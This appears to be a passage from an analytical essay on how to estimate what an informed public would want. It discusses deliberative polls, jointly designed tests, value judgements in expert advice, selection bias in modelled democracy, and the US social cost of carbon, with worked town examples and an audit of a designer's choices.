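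Earlier figures for this poll counted only those who had taken a side, and they hide its largest change.

| | Resume construction | Halt construction | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| After study materials | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| After the three-day session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

Support for resuming grew by about 21 points and support for halting by about 12. On a final question with no undecided option, 59.5% chose resuming and 40.5% chose halting. The process mainly helped people make up their minds and did not change which camp was ahead.

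The evidence that the materials were balanced is encouraging but limited. About 93% of the Korean panel said they would respect the result even if it went against their own view, which suggests that few felt cheated. Both camps' willingness to finish is better evidence, because they knew what the booklet had left out, and participants usually don't. Someone who has never heard that a bus plan relies on a temporary grant cannot complain that the briefing left it out. Organisers should therefore report balance ratings separately for people who began on each side, and should ask knowledgeable outsiders to rate the balance too.

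A stronger check would be an experiment in which three random groups of 400 town residents each read a different briefing: one written by the tax's supporters alone, one by its opponents alone, and the joint version. Suppose support is 60% after the supporters' briefing and 44% after the opponents'. A joint briefing that gives 52% plausibly conveys both cases, but one that gives 60% has the same effect as the supporters' own. The opponents may have a weak case, or editing may have removed their best facts. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives the arbiter a reason to investigate. With groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce differences of up to 7 points.

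### How joint design fails

The most serious failure is leaving out a third position. Two camps can agree on every detail of a test because they share an assumption that somebody else rejects. In the consciousness study, many of the loudest critics supported neither theory. In the town, supporters and opponents of the bus tax might both ignore residents who want to pay for buses by charging drivers. The sign of this failure is that a group of informed people objects to the question itself rather than to either answer.

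The Korean committee partly avoided this by asking about the future of nuclear power as well as the two reactors. A 53% majority of the panel wanted to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power, though most also wanted to finish the reactors. If the committee had asked only about Shin-Kori, either camp could have presented the result as a verdict on nuclear power as a whole. But supporters of nuclear power complained that the committee had gone beyond its task when it recommended a reduction. Adding a question can include a missing position but also break the agreement about the study's purpose, so the camps should agree on the full list of questions at the start.

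Compromise can produce items too bland to test anything useful. If each side may veto any fact that might hurt it, the test will contain only facts that neither side minds, such as the name of the bus company. Suppose 90% of the town gets full marks on such a test, and 47% of these people favour the tax, compared with 37% of the rest. Reported support is 0.9 × 47 + 0.1 × 37, or 46%. If home ownership makes no difference here, the estimate of informed support is 47%, so the information effect is one point. The opponents would keep their majority, but the test would have left out every fact that might have weakened their case.

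Signs of a bland test are that almost everyone passes, or that scores are unrelated to opinions on any item the camps had argued about. Limiting the number of vetoes helps, as does publishing each rejected item with the name of the camp that vetoed it. A camp that removed the tax's annual cost, or the number of residents without cars, would then have to explain why.

A veto over the whole study is more dangerous than a veto over one item. Either camp can threaten to leave, and the threat gets stronger as the deadline approaches, because the organiser has spent more money and needs both names on the report. The camp that prefers the status quo gains most, since a collapsed study leaves things as they are. The usual signs of this pressure are late concessions to one side and unexplained changes to an agreed text. Kahneman's rule that the arbiter may publish with one side if the other leaves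 removes much of the incentive to make the threat, though it may be hard to enforce if the side that leaves represents half the town.

Unequal resources are harder to see. In South Korea, supporters of the reactors could draw on the knowledge of university nuclear engineers and the state company building the reactors, while many of their opponents came from environmental groups. The opponents' advantage was that the president had campaigned for their position. In the town, a bus company might send an economist and a lawyer to meet two retired volunteers. An organiser can compare how many hours each side has spent, how many experts it has, and how many of its objections remain unanswered on the final day. Paying both camps equally, or giving them the same neutral research assistant, narrows the gap without anyone having to judge whose case deserves more help.

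Finally, an organiser who picks the opponents can choose people who won't argue hard. A moderate critic may sincerely disagree with the organiser without knowing the arguments a campaigner would make. Opponents can also differ from the other side in ways unrelated to the dispute. In the AI-risk project, the concerned participants were subject experts and most of the sceptics were general forecasters, so the disagreement may partly reflect how the two groups approach predictions of any kind. Designers do no better when they try to represent their opponents themselves. In their second economics test, Buturovic and Klein added statements that challenged their own side, and Markley, who shared many of their views, thought several of the statements unfair.

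The simplest check is to ask the groups whether the opponents represent them. If the town's campaign against the bus tax has never heard of the person who approved the briefing on its behalf, the report should not describe the design as adversarial.

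## Whether the designer's discretion is removed or only moved

Rival definitions, full reports and joint design all take choices away from a single designer, but someone else may then make those choices. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about a general version of this problem, which is whether experts can advise on policy without settling questions of value for everyone else.

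### Conditions instead of a verdict

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements. Evidence never rules out every doubt, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, most people would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, a designer who announces that an informed majority backs the bus tax, on an estimate of 52% with a margin of error of 5 points, has decided how bad it would be to impose an unwanted tax by mistake.

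Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who act on it decide whether that is probable enough. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of proof suits both uses. In the town, the designer would report a 78% chance that informed support is above half, counting only sampling error. The council could then require 95% if it was more worried about imposing an unwanted tax, or act on 60% if it was more worried about losing its last buses.

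Jeffrey's method suits sampling error but not the definition of "informed", because what residents ought to know has no probability. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) adds that advisers can report a range, say only that something is possible, or state a conditional finding. Betz argues that an adviser who puts a disputed value in the "if" part of a sentence no longer asserts it. The honest one-sentence summary of the town's results has this form, giving a separate range of support for each meaning of "informed". The council then decides what residents ought to know, and the designer doesn't need to have a view.

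Betz defends this on democratic grounds, arguing that elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, similarly wants advisers to state social values as separate premises and to offer several policy packages that serve different goals. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, holds that Rudner's modern followers have not refuted Jeffrey.

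Betz also wants advisers to keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that plutonium is toxic, and only then report it. He follows the UN climate panel's guidance to its authors, which describes six levels of knowledge. At the lowest, researchers understand a process poorly and should say so. At the next, they know the direction of a change but not its size, and at the highest they can give a full probability distribution. The EU estimates belong near the bottom. In all the published models, opinion moved towards Remain, but by between 2.5 and 10.6 points, so a designer who followed the guidance would report the direction and leave out the average.

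Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, give experts a more ambitious role. They reject the idea that politicians can set the goals and leave experts to find the means, because the side effects of the means may change people's minds about the goals. A government that aims to limit global warming to 2°C, for example, might want a different goal if the cheapest way of doing so used so much land for energy crops that food prices rose. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want experts to map several complete paths, each with its goals, means and consequences, and the public to debate the map.

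A map of the bus tax would show the consequences of each definition as well as the two percentages. If the council adopts the civics definition, it will impose a tax that 540 of the town's 1,000 residents said they did not want, whereas nothing changes if it adopts the bus-plan definition. Councillors who see this might reconsider what "informed" ought to mean, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch would encourage them to do. But they could also pick whichever definition gives the answer they like, which fixing the definitions in advance was meant to prevent. The council can get most of the benefit without that risk by working through invented results before the survey and asking what it would do if the two definitions disagreed.

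Edenhofer and Kowarsch also want experts to check what happened after a policy took effect. Two years into the tax, the town could ask residents whether they were glad to have it. Their answers would come closer than any simulation to Mansbridge's ideal of opinions people hold after living with the consequences.

### Choices that come before the conditions

Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown criticised Edenhofer and Kowarsch's proposal in a 2017 chapter. Their main point, as Hicks summarises it in *Exploring Inductive Risk*, is "choice amplification", meaning that choices multiply so fast that nobody can work through the possible policy paths without making value-laden decisions along the way. In his later article *For Values in Science*, Brown adds that these earlier decisions can have consequences quite different from those of the final one, so a politician who makes the final decision has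 not thereby made the others. He concludes that advisers can hand over a few value-laden choices but not all of them.

Suppose the town's designer faces ten unsettled choices, each with two options. A complete conditional report would contain 1,024 sentences beginning with "if", one for each combination of options. Councillors might read eight, which is enough to cover three of the choices. The designer has to decide which three the council will see, and either settle the other seven or average over them.

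Edenhofer and Kowarsch concede that nobody can map every path and that selecting the paths can bias the result. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's warning that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". Their remedy is to involve policymakers and other interested people in the selection. This is sensible, but it moves the choice to whoever gets invited.

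The philosopher Katie Steele made a related argument in 2012. Advisers usually have to translate their beliefs into whatever format the decision-maker uses, and a rough translation can err in either direction, so the adviser has to judge which error is worse. The UN climate panel, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "about as likely as not" for one between 33% and 66%. With a margin of error of 5 points, an estimate of 51.0% informed support gives a 65% chance of a majority, and an estimate of 51.2% gives 68%. A difference of 0.2 points in the estimate therefore determines whether the council reads that an informed majority is "likely". If the designer can't tell those two estimates apart, something other than the evidence has to settle which word to use.

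The designer also has to word the condition. "If residents knew the bus plan" is short enough for a summary, but it could mean that they answered all ten questions on a test correctly, or at least eight. Suppose the estimate is 45% with the first pass mark and 51% with the second. Either figure would fit the wording, so a designer who wrote only "knew the bus plan" would have chosen between them without telling anyone. The designer can add the pass mark, the list of questions, the treatment of "don't know" answers and the wording of the question about the tax, but people are less likely to read the sentence as it gets longer, even though each addition makes it more accurate.

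Betz's rule of weakening a claim until it is certain can also make the claim less useful. A very wide range may be as safe as a statement about plutonium, but it is likely to send the council back to the ordinary survey. Brown argues that advisers must trade certainty against usefulness, and that the right balance depends partly on values. Leaving a choice to chance does not remove the designer's discretion either. Betz points out that it is hard to say which values a scientist adopts by rolling a die, but Brown reports the reply that a scientist who rolls the die to avoid a value judgement already has a value-based reason for doing so. In the town, a die would also pick only from the tests on the list, so whoever wrote the list would set the odds.

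Betz is right about the definition of "informed", because a designer can calculate what follows from a civics test and from a bus-plan test without believing that either is the right standard, just as a tax adviser can work out a bill under two parties' proposals. But Havstad, Brown and Steele are right about the selection, wording and simplification of the conditions, which the designer cannot hand over completely. Brown says that most specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science, but he separates that issue from the question of how to manage the values that remain, which is the question that matters to a council. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that weighing social consequences would mean framing society's decisions and assessing their full effects, which is too much to ask of individual scientists, and this is a reason for designers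 to hand over what they can.

A designer who can report only a few conditions should therefore give the council those that concern what people ought to know and could flip the verdict. A complete report on the regression method would also have to include a factual condition, "if nothing we failed to record separates high scorers from low scorers". The designer could give the council that condition too, but councillors are no better able than the designer to tell whether it is true.

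### Errors that every condition shares

The philosopher David Estlund objected to John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. Educated people may share biases because they tend to be richer or whiter than everyone else. A government could adjust the weights until the educated voters matched the population in class and race. But Estlund argued that a reasonable citizen could still suspect that some other trait, which nobody could name, was more common among educated people and distorted their judgement. He did not claim that such a trait exists. The suspicion mattered because he held that a political system is legitimate only if nobody can reasonably object to it.

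Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, turn this suspicion into a statistical argument about selection bias. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. Likewise, political knowledge might improve everyone's judgement, but knowledgeable people might still judge worse than others if whatever led them to acquire the knowledge also worsens their judgement.

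Some people have better opportunities to learn, as in Estlund's examples of class and race, and others have stronger motives. As Brennan points out, the wish to vote well is a weak motive. People who study politics closely therefore probably have another one, and a common one is to win arguments for a side they have already chosen. A test of political facts will then partly select partisans. Ingham and Wiens also cite evidence that conscientious people get better grades and, in some countries, lean conservative. The trait need not be a fault. In one of their examples, members of a racial minority are less likely to go to university and rightly distrust a party with a racist past. If the other party has the better policy, the less educated group will be more likely to vote for it, for reasons unrelated to the policy.

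Ingham and Wiens apply the argument to Brennan's simulated oracle. They ask why some people get full marks and others with the same demographic details do not. Ambition, partisanship and personality are plausible explanations, and each can affect political opinions independently of knowledge.

A variation on the town example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose housing makes no difference, 200 of the 1,000 residents are political enthusiasts, and knowledge has no effect on anyone's opinion of the bus tax.

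| | Number | Full marks in civics | Favour the tax, whatever their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 200 | 60% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 10% | 40% |

Reported support is 460 out of 1,000, or 46%. Of the 200 people with full marks, 120 are enthusiasts and 80 are not, and 116 of the 200 (58%) favour the tax. A survey that did not record enthusiasm would therefore give estimates of 58% for informed support and 12 points for the information effect. The true effect is zero, so support would remain a minority, at 46%, if everyone were informed.

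As with the three EU models, averaging more specifications would not remove an error that they all share. If b is that error and s is the typical size of the errors that differ between specifications, the typical error of an average of n estimates is

```
√(b² + s²/n)
```

With b at 12 points and s at 3, a single estimate is typically off by 12.4 points, and the average of a hundred estimates by 12.0. A statistically significant result can still contain this kind of error. In Ahlstrom-Vij's main EU model, the link between knowledge and voting Remain had a p-value of 0.0007, so chance alone would very rarely produce a link that strong. But the p-value does not show whether knowledge or something correlated with it produced the link. Simulated respondents also share errors of this kind.

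A rival specification can expose the problem only if it uses information that the others lack. If the town's survey had asked people how interested they were in politics, controlling for interest would have lowered the estimate to 46%. Designers can therefore learn more by adding a question about motives than by running many regressions without it.

A better protection is to inform a random sample of people. Ingham and Wiens discuss a proposal by Claudio López-Guerra to choose a random group of citizens before each election, put them through a programme that builds their competence, and let only them vote. If everyone in the group takes part, its members differ from the public only in what they have learned. Brennan's version adds an exam at the end, which brings back the selection bias because some kinds of people will pass more often than others.

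For the same reason, a deliberative poll avoids this bias if nearly everyone invited takes part and stays to the end. Its briefing may still be slanted, but unlike the hidden trait in a regression, which nobody chose or can see, the briefing has a named author and opponents can read it.

Ingham and Wiens's argument does not undermine expertise in general. People who know engineering also tend to have particular backgrounds and personalities, but those rarely affect which of two bridge designs they prefer, and a panel can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. Politics is different because almost everything about a person's life can affect how they vote.

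### Whether elections do any better

Ahlstrom-Vij replies to Estlund with a dilemma. If a critic names a trait that the model leaves out, statisticians should add it to improve the model. A critic who says only that some bias might exist is demanding certainty, which no voting system can offer. Ordinary elections may also fail to reflect what people want, because of faulty equipment, low turnout, rigged district boundaries or voter suppression. If an unspecified possibility of bias made modelled democracy illegitimate, it would make every election illegitimate too.

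He is right about certainty. In the 2016 referendum, about 28% of registered voters did not vote, the winning margin was under four points, and the count did not measure what the non-voters wanted. Few people conclude from that alone that the result was illegitimate.

The other half of the dilemma is weaker. Ingham and Wiens name traits, including partisan motivation and personality, so under Ahlstrom-Vij's rule the response is to build a better model. But surveys often don't measure these traits, so analysts would need a new survey before they could add them, and another critic could then name a different trait.

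People can also find and correct errors in elections. Officials can publish turnout, redraw a rigged boundary, and recount the ballots to check whether the first count was right. A modelled result describes choices that nobody made, so there is nothing to recount. Many people also value elections partly because everyone's ballot counts the same, a reason that would hold even if the result were a poor guide to what people would want with more information.

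Most importantly, Ahlstrom-Vij answers a charge that Ingham and Wiens don't make. They claim only that nobody has given a good reason to expect better results from modelled democracy than from an election, not that its results would be worse or that it would be illegitimate. If both systems might be biased in unknown ways, that is no reason to replace one with the other. Ahlstrom-Vij's reply may save modelled democracy from being ruled out in principle, but its supporters still need evidence that the simulated change comes from knowledge.

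### An official list of estimates

The United States government has spent years doing something close to what Betz recommends. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials use it to decide whether a regulation, such as a fuel economy standard, is worth its cost.

Most of the damage would come far in the future, so the answer depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which the value of a future dollar shrinks for each year of delay. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as $13.80 today at a rate of 2%, $5.20 at 3%, 76 cents at 5% and 12 cents at 7%. Economists can learn something about the right rate from interest rates, but how much people alive now owe to people born later is an ethical question.

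The economists who built the main climate models each made their own assumptions about discounting. In 2010 a working group of federal agencies under President Obama ran three of those models with the same set of discount rates and published an estimate of the social cost of carbon for each rate. Later administrations chose their own rates.

| Who set the figures | Discount rates | Damage counted | Dollars per tonne |
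|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's working group, 2010 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | Worldwide | 5, 21, 35 |
| Agencies in Trump's first term, from 2017 | 7%, 3% | United States only | About 1 and 7 |
| Biden's working group, 2021 | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | Worldwide | 14, 51, 76 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% | Worldwide | 120, 190, 340 |

The 2010 row is for emissions in that year, in 2007 dollars, and the other rows are for emissions in 2020, in dollars of slightly different years. In January 2025 President Trump abolished the working group again, and that May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. Going into 2026, most federal decisions therefore used no figure.

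The choice of discount rate passed from modellers to officials, and everyone could see how officials used it because the estimates were public. In 2017 agencies kept the three models but counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the estimate to roughly a seventh at the same 3% rate. Anyone who knew the earlier estimates could tell that the drop did not come from a change in the climate or the models. Opponents could also go to court. In 2020 a federal court in California threw out the repeal of a methane rule, partly because the government had ignored damage abroad. In 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the Biden administration's estimates, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold within weeks.

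But the list did not bind anyone. The 2010 figures included none at a 7% rate and none for domestic damage alone, and officials who wanted such figures added them. In 2025 officials discarded the list. The 2010 group told agencies to consider all its figures but called the one at 3% "central", and most people quoted that one. A council that receives estimates under several definitions of "informed" could likewise commission another test, ignore all the estimates, or repeat only the one the designer called central.

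Some choices also stayed with the modellers. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank 2017) discusses how the economists who build such models should represent a small and uncertain chance of catastrophe. Some economists, notably Martin Weitzman, have argued that avoiding catastrophe should shape the whole analysis. An official who picks a discount rate has no say in how the model treats catastrophe. The social cost of carbon resembles an informed-opinion estimate because the people who receive the list can choose between its entries but can't easily see what they all have in common.

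### When spreading choices out makes rigging harder

Moving a choice to someone else can be worthwhile even if the choice remains. A councillor who picks the civics definition has to defend that choice to voters, whereas a statistician who picks it may never have to mention it. Opponents can also criticise that one choice without rejecting the whole estimate.

Spreading choices among several people is also supposed to make an estimate harder to rig, but whether it does depends on how their choices combine. Suppose a single designer has a 20% chance of being dishonest, and the council replaces this person with three separate bodies, each with an independent 20% chance of being dishonest.

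| What it takes to fix the verdict | Chance that somebody can |
|---|---|
| One designer makes every choice | 20% |
| Any one of three bodies can do it alone | 49% |
| Two of the three must be dishonest | 10% |
| All three must be dishonest | 0.8% |

If one body picks the definition, another the sample and a third the model, and any of these choices can change the verdict, then dividing them makes rigging more than twice as likely. If instead each body runs its own definition, and the estimates override the ballot only when every definition gives the same winner, then forcing an override requires corrupting all three bodies. Corrupting one is still enough to block an override, so this arrangement protects the ballot result much better than it protects the informed estimate. These figures assume that the bodies are independent. If one party appoints all three, the chance of rigging returns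 to about 20%.

### An audit of the choices that remain

The person judging an estimate can check this by listing every remaining choice and answering four questions about each one.

1. Who makes the choice?
2. Who can see it?
3. Who can contest it, meaning force a new calculation and not just complain?
4. Could a different choice flip the verdict?

The table below applies these questions to Ahlstrom-Vij's simulated EU referendum, in which the verdict is that an informed public would have voted Remain.

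| Choice | Who makes it | Who can see it | Who can contest it | Could it flip the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining "informed" by a test of British politics | The survey team wrote the test and Ahlstrom-Vij adopted it | Any reader | Someone who can pay for a new survey | Unknown, since nobody tried a test about the EU |
| Using four of the six test items | Ahlstrom-Vij, after a statistical check | Readers of the appendix | Anyone, using the public data | Probably not, since Remain also led when he and Allen used all six |
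| Dropping people with missing answers | Ahlstrom-Vij | Readers of the appendix | Anyone, using the public data | Probably not, though it put Leave ahead in the reported vote |
| Holding certain characteristics constant | Ahlstrom-Vij | Any reader, since he published three versions | Anyone, for characteristics in the survey | Not among the three, though the lowest estimate is within the margin of error |
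| Assuming that every informed person votes | Ahlstrom-Vij | Any reader | Anyone, using the public data | No, since Remain had 55% when he allowed abstention |
| Averaging the three models | Ahlstrom-Vij | Any reader | Any reader, with a calculator | No, since all three are above half |
| Relying on votes that people recalled a year later | The survey team | Any reader | Nobody, since the moment has passed | Unknown |
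| Treating high scorers as otherwise like low scorers | The method requires it | Readers who know the method | Someone who names a trait and measures it | Yes, if the hidden traits add about 4.5 points to the main estimate |

On most rows Ahlstrom-Vij does well. He described his choices and the survey data are public, so readers can see how he used his discretion even where nobody else shared it. They can check some choices with simple arithmetic. For example, his main model estimates 67 quantities, which requires at least 670 people by a common rule of thumb, and he had 1,467.

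The first and last rows need attention because they could reverse the verdict and outsiders can't test them without new data. The definition of "informed" is a value judgment, so the designer could let Leave and Remain campaigners each write a test about the EU and include both in the survey. Whether high and low scorers resemble each other is a factual question that campaigners and politicians can't settle by choosing an answer. Testing it would require survey questions about interest in politics and strength of partisanship or, better still, a deliberative poll on the same issue.

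An auditor can also quantify the last row. The main model moved Remain from 49.4% to 54.5%, so hidden traits would have to account for about nine tenths of that shift to erase Remain's informed majority. For the model that holds authoritarian attitudes constant, the figure is about three quarters. In the town of political enthusiasts, hidden traits accounted for the whole shift. Nobody knows the share in the EU case, but a reader can judge whether nine tenths seems plausible more easily than they can judge an unspecified bias.

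A real modelled election would do worse on the third question than the research did. Anyone can download the survey and rerun Ahlstrom-Vij's models because the respondents were volunteers in a study. In an election, the same file would link each citizen's vote to their income, religion and score on a knowledge test. Publishing it could reveal how individuals voted, especially in a small town, and keeping it secret would leave only the government able to check the result. The council would have to give a court or an independent statistical office full access to the data and the power to order a new calculation. The same four questions also apply to appointing the people who make and check these choices.
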